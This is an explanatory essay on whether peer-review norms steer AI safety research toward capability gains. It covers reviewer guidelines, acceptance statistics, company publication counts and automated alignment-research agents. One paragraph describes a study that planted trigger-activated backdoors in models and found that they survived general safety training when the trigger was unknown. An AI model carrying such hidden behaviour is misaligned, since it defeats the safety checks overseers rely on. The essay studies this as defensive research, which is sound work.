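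A fair comparison would also hold safety constant. SafeChain appears to lose less performance than direct refusals in the first two rows, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test questions. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring the capability lost in reaching a fixed level of safety. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort of reaching such a level grows with model size. Canale's own analysis, of small text classifiers, measures development effort instead, and found that the computing power needed to keep successful attacks below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60. A classifier ten times larger would need about four times as much computing power, which would be a smaller share of the total used to train it.

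These results support the adoption argument by showing that large safety gains can come with little loss in reasoning, at least in open models weaker than the leading commercial ones. They don't support insisting on a performance gain, because most of the better methods in the table leave the general score about where it was, and a reviewer who required a gain would have to reject them.

### Scores as evidence that a method works

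The best reason to demand numbers is that safety methods can sound sensible and fail. SafeChain introduced a dataset for making reasoning models safer and reported that it worked. When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the dataset, the model's safety score on a set of adversarial questions fell from 0.73 to 0.49. Lee and colleagues found that training Qwen3-1.7B on it raised the rate of harmful answers from 36% to 58% on one test, though it lowered the rate on two others. Nobody could have learned of these effects just by reading the dataset's carefully reasoned refusals.

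Researchers can also use numbers to detect improvements too small to see in a handful of examples. Human judges can do some of this work, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. A good test can also outlast the methods it was built to compare. ImageNet remained useful long after most image-recognition techniques that preceded AlexNet had lost their influence.

All of this supports asking for a safety score, but not a capability score. SafeChain's failures are visible in safety results alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika want measurable safety problems but oppose capability externalities. A reviewer can likewise demand strong evidence that a safety method works without caring whether it makes the model better at mathematics.

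However, a demand for numbers favors whatever the available tests can detect. Direct refusals do extremely well on harmful questions, and their main fault shows up only on a separate test of harmless ones. Researchers could fix that misleading metric by adding another, but they can't do so when they don't know what to test for. Canale planted backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off, in models of five sizes. Training with 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior when the trainers knew the trigger, but when they didn't, it survived general safety training at four of the five sizes. The repaired and unrepaired models would score similarly on a safety test that never includes the trigger, so a reviewer who relied on that test could not tell which method had worked.

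### Safety properties that are capabilities

An assistant that cannot distinguish a question about killing a frozen computer program from one about killing a person will refuse harmless requests or help with harmful ones. Safety therefore depends on a capability, understanding what a user wants. In a 2022 paper quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, researchers at Anthropic wrote that behaving in an aligned way "is just another capability". If they are right, a rule against capability gains would forbid some improvements that safety researchers want, and a higher task score may be a sign that a safety method is working.

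Some comparisons between models fit this argument. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It attributes their safety to their ability to reason and reflect before answering. Two of the three came from OpenAI, however, so OpenAI's safety training could also explain the result.

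Experiments that change the reasoning within one model or model family suggest the opposite. In the study by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Jia and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, and found that its safety score on questions about deception fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when reasoning was switched on. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) also found that two models with strong general reasoning did significantly worse on safety tasks than a model trained specifically to reason about safety.

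A model can have the understanding it needs to be safe and still not act on it. Lee and colleagues built their method on the assumption that a model that complies with a harmful request often knows enough to recognise the harm, and that a one-line hint can bring that knowledge out. Xie and colleagues found that ten training examples were enough to produce effective refusals. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what is dangerous, so they probably changed how it used what it already knew.

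A mechanism that serves both performance and safety can still add overhead when it is used for safety. One reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* gave the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. The agent can check whether the action will succeed, whether it will hurt anyone, or both. Planning ahead may make the agent more capable, but checking for harm still takes a little extra time.

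The inseparability of safety and capability is therefore a good reason not to penalise a safety paper for a capability gain when the model behaved unsafely because of poor understanding. But it gives reviewers no reason to expect a gain from a method meant to change how a model responds to requests it already understands.

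## The view that companies and funders do the steering, not conferences

Money from companies and funders may explain most of the apparent influence of conferences. Companies invest in safety methods that make better products, funders pay for some of the rest, and conferences accept papers on topics that this money has already made popular. One funder, DARPA, created much of the demand for benchmark scores. If companies and funders determine the direction of research, a conference that stopped asking for performance gains would change little. The evidence comes from work on what companies research and why, none of which was designed to measure the influence of conferences.

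### Safety work that industry would fund anyway

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas from 0 to 10 on how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. His score for robustness to changing conditions fell from 5 to 3 to 1, because companies need reliable systems before they can sell them. Preference learning, which includes RLHF, fell from 5 to 1 to 0, because advertisers have always wanted to model what people like. Interpretability, which makes a system's reasoning understandable to people, fell from 8 to 6, and he expected it to reach 2 as companies found that it sped up product development.

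Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, has no such customers, and its scores changed little, at 9, 8 and 7. Critch thought that about half the world's progress in it came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls all the scores "entirely subjective".

Critch also gave robustness and preference learning only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness against existential risk, because he thought that progress in them mostly brings release dates forward. If a company releases a system once its reliability reaches 8 out of 10, better research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable system. Paul Christiano objected, in the discussion below the essay, that companies weigh several qualities together. If the company instead releases a system when reliability and speed add up to 12, research that raises reliability from 6 to 8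 allows a release at speed 4 instead of 6, so customers get a slower but more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other qualities in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data. If Christiano is right, safety work done for commercial reasons still makes the released systems safer. Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, so he too thought that some of what companies want is useful for safety.

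### What the companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorized the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, where researchers post papers without peer review. They included 80 papers that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and that either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked at one of the companies. They read each paper's title and abstract, chose the single category that fit best, and checked their choices with a language model.

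They then considered how each category would help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation and make its products more useful. The table shows the counts and their judgement of usefulness.

| Research category | Papers | Expected effect on the usefulness of products |
|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 | Large, because models respond more helpfully |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | Indirect, through better understanding of models |
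| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses, sometimes at a cost in peak performance |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Some lessons for building more capable systems |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could limit what systems can do |
| Honesty | 3 | Large, because users can rely on the answers |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning) | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
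| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | None, apart from allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Valuable as companies deploy more agents |
| Control (containing a model that may be misaligned) | 0 | None, apart from allowing wider use |

Human feedback, interpretability and robustness, which Critch had expected industry to fund, account for 60 of the 80 papers. His forecast relied on commercial incentives and made no assumption about reviewers. Its success is only modest evidence against the influence of conferences, because someone who considered only reviewers' tastes might also have picked human feedback and robustness, where researchers have scores to improve. Researchers could also submit the 80 papers to conferences, so reviewers may have influenced that work too.

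Usefulness explains only part of the ranking. Research on honesty would make products much more dependable but had only three papers, while interpretability had 19, though its benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interest in interpretability may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives that all companies share. Regulation helps explain the work on testing, which the European Union's AI Act requires for some models. A company that develops the tests can also influence how hard they are to pass.

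Companies may avoid some safety research for reasons unrelated to performance. Building a deceptive model to study deception (a "model organism") may alarm the public, and if one of the company's products later causes harm, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew of the danger. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, the safety of interacting systems and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money. Funders can supply that money. For example, a British government agency committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, a kind of safety by design.

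### Later counts and unpublished work

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies with 795 from six American universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. Over that period, the companies focused more on alignment and testing before release, and less on bias. A keyword search found that only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once systems are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical advice and legal liability.

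Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. But the universities have no such sales to protect, and their figure was only 6%. Lack of access, which Strauss and colleagues also discuss, may explain more of the gap, because companies keep the records of how people use their systems and outside researchers can hardly study problems that appear only in those records.

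Published papers are also a poor guide to how much effort companies put into safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to classify 378 publications by title and found the safety share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the count omitted posts published only on Anthropic's alignment blog, and that companies publish little of the research that makes their main models more capable. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may also withhold safety research that improves capability, because competitors could use it. If so, the published record understates how far companies favor safety methods that improve capability.

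### Research agents that need a score

AI agents can now do some alignment research, so far on problems with a numerical score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves.

The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% scores (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and cost about $18,000.

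Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains that the team chose a problem with a single objective measure and that most alignment problems are less neat. The measure also rewards task performance directly, since the agents raised it by making the strong model more accurate at predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. One of the agents' best methods brought no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.

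Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents tried to improve a small model on three to five safety benchmarks at once. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it was zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. An automatic check disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

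The check required only that capability not fall, which is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. It was still hard to pass the check and also score above zero on safety. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and for three of those problems none of their ideas did both. The agents overtook the best human idea on every problem, after 6.4 hours on average, but unlike the humans, they could revise their ideas after seeing results.

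No conference reviewer took part, but the benchmark scores still determined which methods were kept and which problems the agents could work on. Chen and colleagues write that where a failure has no benchmark, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". An agent cost them about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a company or funder that wants more results for its money has a strong new reason to choose problems that can be scored.

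In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why this could distort alignment research more than capability research. Capability researchers can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and must judge what the results imply, but human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong. Wen and colleagues hope that handing well-defined problems to agents will free people for the vaguer ones. That depends on whether employers and funders keep paying people to work on the vaguer problems.

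Past publications also influence the agents. Chen and colleagues had their agents review the literature first, and 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, followed one established approach. In a single trial without the review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 29.4% with it. Approaches that conferences favored in the past could therefore still shape research that no conference reviews.

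### Academics still need conferences

Universities produced two-thirds of the papers that Strauss and colleagues counted, and doctoral students need publications and have no product to improve. Safety funders also have limited direct influence. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count, links only 150 of that year's 954 safety papers to the safety organisations and funders it tracks. In the online discussion of *IAPS*, Zach Stein-Perlman's summary of the mapping study, one reader judged that research outside the companies had probably produced more differential safety progress in total than research inside them. If that is right, a bias in conference reviewing could do considerable harm even if companies ignored conferences.

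Companies can still influence academics indirectly. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. A student who extends a well-known company method follows the company's lead and also gets a baseline that reviewers will recognise. Commercial demand could make a method popular, and reviewing could then keep it popular.

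### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on four points. The "known cases" in the last row are safe reinforcement learning, learning from human feedback and robustness research.

| Point in dispute | If conferences steer research toward capability | If a performance gain is a fair demand | If companies and funders do the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers reward capability gains in safety papers? | Yes. Of two equally safe methods, the one that also raises capability is likelier to be accepted. | Reviewers mainly want proof that a method works at a tolerable cost, and credit a capability gain as evidence of that. | Perhaps, but they are following preferences that companies have already set. |
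| Does this change what conferences publish? | Yes. Methods that improve only safety are scarcer at conferences than in research that no conference reviewed. | Yes, for the better. The missing papers mostly describe methods that fail or that nobody would use. | Hardly. Research that companies post on their own websites has the same tilt. |
| Are safety metrics separate from capability? | They can be, so reviewers could reward safety alone. | Often not, because safe behaviour depends on understanding. | Some are, but companies do little work on those. |
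| In the known cases, did the norm choose the method? | Yes. Researchers neglected alternatives that lacked a gain reviewers would credit. | Only in that it favored the method that worked better. | No. Commercial interest came first and most of the papers followed. |

Companies could shape safety techniques whether or not reviewers reward capability gains, so evidence about reviewers can't settle the question. The order of events in the known cases is a better test. If a method dominated the conferences before any company had a use for it, commercial demand can't explain its early success.

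## What reviewers are told and what they reward

The written instructions for reviewers don't require safety papers to show capability gains. ICLR tells reviewers to consider whether a paper contributes new and valuable knowledge, which "does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results" (results better than any reported before). ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, lists failure to beat the state of the art as a poor reason to criticise a paper.

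NeurIPS is less direct. Its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) list several criteria under significance: whether a paper addresses a difficult task "in a better way than previous work", whether others will build on its ideas, whether it advances understanding, and whether it offers unique data or a unique approach. A paper can do well on the last three without a better performance score than earlier work.

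The rules also leave open what a paper has to be better at. In the invented table of chat assistants, refusal training improves only the safety score. Within the rules, one reviewer could call that a better way of doing a difficult task, and another could ask why the assistant solves no more problems than before.

NeurIPS's overall scoring scale puts more weight on evaluation than on results. In 2025, the second-highest of six scores called for "good-to-excellent evaluation", and the scale gave limited evaluation as its example of a reason to reject a technically solid paper. Authors can evaluate a method thoroughly even if it brings no gains, but this is easier in a field with established benchmarks. Someone with a new image classifier can test it on ImageNet against dozens of baselines, while someone with a new way to detect deception in a language model may have to build the test first.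 Reviewers could therefore favor capability research without caring about capability, much like the reviewers in the conference model who discounted a safety score because it was unreliable.

### Five types of paper at NeurIPS

In 2026 NeurIPS began asking authors in its main track to choose one of five contribution types. NeurIPS (2026) said it wanted to encourage a wider range of papers. Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper but interpret the criteria differently depending on the type, and nobody can change a paper's type after submission. The table combines NeurIPS's 2026 guidelines for the five types with its 2026 rules for new benchmarks, which belong to a separate track for evaluations and datasets.

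| Type of paper | Does it have to beat earlier methods? | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| General | Not explicitly, though doing a difficult task better counts as significance | Sound claims that other people can use or learn from |
| Theory | No, and experiments are optional | Correct proofs and reasonable assumptions |
| Use-Inspired | No, but authors of a new method should compare it with existing ones | A close fit to the needs of real users outside the conference |
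| Concept & Feasibility | No | A highly novel idea that could change how people work |
| Negative Results | No | A surprising finding about an important question, with an analysis of its causes |
| New benchmark (separate track) | No: "Beating a baseline is not required" | A meaningful gap in what researchers can measure |

Some safety research should benefit. Researchers in agent foundations can submit theorems without experiments. Researchers submitting a Use-Inspired paper can choose robustness or interpretability as their metric if their users need it. NeurIPS also widened its general description of originality. In 2025 the description mentioned new tasks and methods, and it now also mentions new metrics and ways of framing a problem. That could help researchers who think the existing measures of safety are poor.

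NeurIPS sets a high bar for Concept & Feasibility papers, the category that seems to suit an unproven safety idea best, and both of its example papers report good performance. One introduced capsule networks, in which the routing of output between groups of artificial neurons depends on the input. The paper reports tests only on tasks derived from the MNIST digits, where the networks did well. The other, on a method for fitting statistical models to large datasets, showed that using more data improved performance. NeurIPS doesn't require such papers to test an idea everywhere it might apply, but it still expects strong support for their claims.

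The bar for Negative Results is also high. The finding has to contradict something that many people believe, and the authors have to explain it through careful experiments or proofs, so a report that an experiment failed is not enough. NeurIPS's two examples are a proof about conflicting fairness criteria, closely related to Chouldechova's, and a 2016 paper on why neural networks do well on data they have not seen. Researchers had credited limits on what a model can represent and explicit penalties on complexity, and the paper showed that neither could account for it. The authors don't have to offer a remedy, so a demonstration that a widely used safety method fails could qualify.

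A paper on refusal training would go into the General category, where the rules have hardly changed, because the method does what its inventors wanted and so isn't a negative result. The new types mainly help people who prove theorems, propose bold ideas or overturn common beliefs. The steering claim is mostly about ordinary methods that only make a system safer. Acceptance rates by type would show how much room the new categories make for unusual work, but little about those ordinary methods.

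### The case for publishing negative results

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that reviewers favor higher scores even while following every written rule. Like Lotfi and colleagues, they think reviewers fall back on performance because it is easier to judge than significance or novelty. They admit that they have had papers rejected for lack of competitive results, but deny writing out of resentment.

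Karl and colleagues define a negative result as a failure to disprove the null hypothesis, the assumption that an experiment tries to disprove. This is usually that a new method predicts no better than existing ones on the relevant problems. They distinguish papers showing that a new method does not beat the best existing ones from papers showing that an existing method is worse than people thought. They believe that conferences accept the second kind more readily. A well-known example of that kind is a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on why recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, were so hard to train.

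They argue, in part, that small gains mean little. They cite an analysis of prediction contests on the website Kaggle, in which the winners' advantage was sometimes smaller than the random error in the evaluation. They also cite a review of machine-learning systems for diagnosing COVID-19 from the first year of the pandemic. The review identified 2,212 studies, examined the 62 most promising, and found no model fit for clinical use. Many of those models had presumably scored well on the data their developers chose.

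Unpublished failures also waste effort because other groups repeat them. Karl and colleagues compare the field to a reinforcement-learning system that never receives negative feedback. Leaving failures unpublished can also make a useless method look good. Suppose 20 groups independently test a safety method that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only groups that find an improvement publish, readers see none of the failures.

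Researchers sometimes report a method's failures when they compare it with their own, as Jia and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did with the SafeChain dataset. A researcher with only the failure to report would have had a harder time publishing. Unreported failures matter more for safety methods than for most others, because a developer who adopts a method that does not work may stop looking for one that does.

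However, reviewers have a reason to be wary of reported failures. A method may fail because its inventors tuned it badly or made a coding error, so one failure usually proves less than one well-tested success. NeurIPS deals with this problem by demanding an analysis of the cause, but this excludes most failures.

Karl and colleagues argue from examples and incentives. They did not sample reviews and count how often reviewers objected to missing gains. Their complaint is about predictive performance in general, and they do not address whether reviewers treat a safety score as performance or ask for a task score as well.

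### Acceptance by topic at ICLR

ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, which makes it the best place to look for reviewers' preferences. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 papers submitted between 2021 and 2026. The study used software to sort them into overlapping topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, then calculated acceptance rates for the 146 topics with enough papers. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%, and the rates for individual topics ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

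Some of that range is due to chance, as in any comparison of so many groups. But 19 topics still differed significantly from the overall rate after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

Some topics may attract stronger researchers, whose better papers could explain the rest of the difference in acceptance rates. To check this, Xu and colleagues compared papers with the same average reviewer score. Among papers that averaged about 5.0 on ICLR's ten-point scale, the five most successful topics had an acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least successful 6.6%. The median difference between two topics at that score in 2026 was much smaller, at 6.2 percentage points. Area chairs evidently respond to something the scores don't capture.

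Xu and colleagues tested several simple explanations for why some topics are reviewed more strictly than others. Reviewers in stricter topics did not report more confidence in their judgments, though they might have if they were more expert. Acceptance rates had not fallen fastest in fast-growing topics, as they should have if those topics attracted weaker papers. Adjusting for how reviewers in each area use the scale removed only about a fifth of the variation between areas. None of these tests rules out a real difference in quality, because reviewers' scores are the only measure of quality available.

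The table gives the rates for a few topics that Xu and colleagues used to compare rising subjects with older ones.

| Topic | Papers in 2026 | Accepted in 2025 (%) | Accepted in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time scaling (letting a model compute for longer before it answers) | 323 | 55.9 | 37.5 |
| Gradient descent (the standard procedure for training networks) | 275 | 36.4 | 34.9 |
| Bandits (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs) | 76 | 34.3 | 32.9 |
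| Mathematical reasoning | 327 | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| Reducing hallucination (a model's confident false statements) | 108 | 41.0 | 28.7 |
| Agents built on language models | 318 | 29.9 | 26.1 |
| Semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image) | 96 | 34.0 | 25.0 |
| Graph neural networks (for data about linked objects) | 444 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Convolutional networks (an older design for images) | 168 | 20.6 | 16.1 |
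| All topics | 18,790 | 32.2 | 28.5 |

Of the topics in the table, hallucination is the closest to safety. Papers on it did better than average in 2025, when there were only 39 of them, and about average in 2026. These results are poor evidence of how reviewers treat pure safety work, because a model that makes fewer false statements is usually also more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy as a capability. A topic covering all of safety, robustness or interpretability would have the same problem, because it would include papers both with and without capability gains.

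The other rows don't fit a simple preference for better scores. Papers on semantic segmentation and convolutional networks, which have long-established benchmarks, did badly, while papers on bandits and gradient descent, which involve a lot of theory, did well. This might be because nearly every paper on an old benchmark reports a small improvement, so an improvement no longer distinguishes one paper from another.

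A preference for fashionable topics explains the table at least as well. The ten rising topics that Xu and colleagues selected had an average acceptance rate of 32.5% in 2026, compared with 24.6% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. In 2025 the rates were 40.5% and 27.5%. A new safety topic could have the same advantage for a year or two whether or not its methods made models more capable.

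Even a perfect list of acceptance rates by topic would not isolate the effect of capability gains. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of safety papers with a capability gain and 20% of those without. A topic in which half the papers have a gain has an acceptance rate of 30%, and a topic in which a fifth have one has a rate of 24%. But reviewers who ignored capability would produce the same two rates if the first topic had somewhat better papers. Telling these cases apart would require comparing papers within a topic that are equally good as safety research but differ in their capability gains.

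Comparisons of papers with equal scores in 2026 also leave out whatever reviewers learned from the authors' replies, because the organisers reset every score to its value before those replies. According to ICLR (2026), somebody had exploited a security flaw during the discussion period to collect and release the names of authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and attempted collusion had followed.

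### A small preference among noisy reviews

Reviewers of the same paper often disagree, which makes any preference for capability gains harder to detect. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) used first-round ratings at ICLR to estimate the correlation between two reviews of one paper. It fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for the 2027 conference, whose reviews were public by November 2026. A correlation of 0 would mean unrelated judgments and 1 would mean identical ones.

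They used these estimates to simulate the conference. If ICLR 2027 accepted the top-rated 32% of its 40,458 papers and then repeated the process with new reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers would be accepted again. A paper in the top tenth by quality would be rejected one time in four, up from about one in eight in 2023. "Quality" here means whatever a paper's reviewers agree on, so a shared preference for capability gains would count as part of it.

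The decline up to 2025 came as clear recommendations to accept became rarer and more papers scored near the cutoff. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, so more careless reviewing was not the cause. For 2027, ICLR papers received about three reviews each, down from about four, and reviewers used a four-level scale instead of a six-level one. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of that year's loss of accuracy to these two changes.

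Random differences between reviewers do not cancel out a preference they all share. If one reviewer underrates a paper, another may make up for it with a higher score, but that cannot happen when every reviewer marks the paper down for the same reason. When many papers are close to the acceptance cutoff, even a slight shared preference affects many decisions.

Arbuzov and colleagues' correlation of 0.19 between reviews can be used to estimate roughly how much a small preference for capability gains would change acceptance rates. If a single review has a variance of 1, the average of three reviews has a variance of 0.19 + 0.81/3, or 0.46, and a standard deviation of 0.68. If every reviewer adds 0.2 to the score of a paper with a capability gain, its average rises by 0.2/0.68, or about 0.3 standard deviations. If half of all submissions have a capability gain and the conference accepts 32%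 overall, it would accept about 37% of the papers with a gain and 27% of equally good papers without one.

To offset the bonus, a paper without the gain would need to be 0.46 standard deviations higher in quality (0.2 divided by the square root of 0.19). With the 2023 correlation of 0.27, it would have needed to be 0.38 higher. A fixed bonus is therefore worth more when reviewers judge quality less accurately. The bonus of 0.2 is an invented figure, and the real one could be zero. The calculation also treats ratings as continuous and leaves out the discussion after the first round.

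That discussion may give a single reviewer a lot of influence. At ICLR, about 30% of the papers that were not withdrawn had one rating at least two points below the others, which were close together. Reviewers raised the low rating for half of these papers. The conference accepted 53% of the papers whose low rating rose and 19% of those whose low rating stayed the same. If the objection was that a safety method brought no improvement on a standard task, the authors had a strong reason to run more experiments to find one. But the records don't give the reasons for the low ratings, and some reviewers may have raised theirs only after acceptance was likely.

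A study with about 340 papers in each group could detect a real preference as large as the one in the example. It would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between acceptance rates of 37% and 27%. Researchers could collect that many safety papers from several years of ICLR, record the safety and capability gains each one reports, and compare the decisions. The studies by Xu and colleagues and by Arbuzov and colleagues can't replace this one because they used ratings and decisions and did not code reviewers' stated reasons.

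NeurIPS would be much harder to study from outside because authors choose whether to release the reviews of a rejected paper, and few do. Xu and colleagues found public reviews for 4,562 accepted papers from 2024 but only 268 rejected ones, although the conference rejected most submissions.

An experiment would give a clearer answer than any of these records. The organisers could take safety papers that report a capability gain, prepare a second version of each without that result, and randomly assign each reviewer one of the two versions. The versions would otherwise be identical, so any consistent difference in ratings would come from the reported gain.

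### Venues that ask for less

Changing who reviews a paper may do more than changing the rules. Xu and colleagues report that papers with unusual kinds of contribution had been at a disadvantage at ACL, the main conference on language processing. In 2023 the organisers matched such papers with suitable reviewers. The disadvantage disappeared, and the unusual papers even had a slight advantage. Those papers were not specifically about safety, and other things may have changed too, but the case suggests that organisers can alter a preference once they have measured it.

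Position papers argue for a view and need no experiments, so they avoid the demand for performance gains. But they have not been easy to publish. In 2025, the first year of its position-paper track, NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered, or about 8%, a third of the main track's rate. Position papers are also unsuited to presenting a new safety method in detail.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Papers don't have to outperform existing methods. NeurIPS lets some journal authors present their work at the conference, which gives a TMLR paper part of the visibility of a conference paper. NeurIPS (2026) lists 64 TMLR papers for its December meeting, while the main track accepts thousands of papers. Several of the 64 present faster or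 more accurate methods, so some authors pursue performance gains even when the journal doesn't require them. They may have learned to do so at conferences, or they may find such methods useful.

Workshops, smaller meetings attached to a conference, are more open to negative results. Karl and colleagues mention one at NeurIPS called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", whose organisers invite unexpected negative results, and another on negative results in language processing. An online journal for such results had published little in recent years. Workshop papers usually count for less in a career than conference papers, so the prospect of a workshop paper gives a student little reason to start a project they expect to fail.

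The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also gave alignment a separate track at its conference in January 2026. AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025), a programme of the talks, lists a session with papers on a system for reporting AI incidents and on a collection of flawed arguments used to test human supervision. Neither subject requires a more capable model. A dedicated track can recruit reviewers who know the safety literature, though they may still apply the expectations of the larger conferences.

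The Alignment Journal goes furthest in trying to fill the gap. Its founders want to publish research that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post receives but has little chance at a machine-learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on an accepted benchmark. They plan to judge whether a paper is sound and whether it deepens understanding. They also intend to pay reviewers, name them, and publish each accepted paper with a reviewer's summary of its contribution and weaknesses. They describe the effects of the emphasis on state-of-the-art results as contentious and poorly understood.

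The founders hoped to take the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and eventually to publish papers within about a month of receiving them. A later post on David Reinstein's page on the forum LessWrong still describes the journal's features and policies as "tentative plans". These announcements describe the journal's design but no published papers, so they don't yet show what researchers would write for a venue without benchmarks.

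The journal's scope would limit that evidence in any case. It will start with conceptual and theoretical work, such as the theory of agents and formal proofs of safety, and experiments that inform that work. Its founders do not plan to accept replications at first. A paper on a practical method like refusal training, which adds little to the theory, would still have to go to a conference for review.

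## What kinds of safety research the conferences publish

If the demand for performance gains changes what conferences publish, safety methods that bring no capability gain should be rarer at conferences than in research that no conference reviewed. Several groups have counted published papers by topic, by type of evidence or by the values their authors express. None recorded whether a method made AI systems more capable, so the counts test the prediction only indirectly.

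### What influential papers emphasised before safety research grew

The closest reading of conference papers covers machine learning as a whole. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) analysed the 100 most-cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable, such as accuracy or simplicity. They also recorded whether the paper mentioned possible harm. For 40% of the papers, two annotators read the same text. They agreed on 87% of the judgements about values, though agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

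Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers. One paper discussed possible negative effects and another mentioned them briefly. The other 98, including papers on identifying people and swapping faces in images, mentioned none. Efficiency appeared as a value in 84 papers, but only 15% of those presented low resource use as a benefit. More often, the benefit of a faster method was that researchers could use it on larger models or more data.

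These papers show what successful authors chose to emphasise, but not whether the emphasis helped them, because the sample has no rejected or little-cited papers for comparison. "Performance" also includes gains on safety metrics. Birhane and colleagues give as one example a sentence crediting a training procedure with "high robust accuracy", which is accuracy under attack. A paper on refusal training would also have counted as valuing performance. Most of the papers in the sample date from before safety research became common.

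### Growth since 2019

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* presents the AI Safety Research Tracker, which covers 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as safety research. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 of 2,701) and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), not counting that year's NeurIPS.

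In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The conferences were the three in the tracker, AAAI's conference, three on language processing and three on ethics. They used one language model to pick out anything that might be safety or ethics research, and another, with longer instructions, to remove papers in which safety or ethics was a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers, whose share of the total rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

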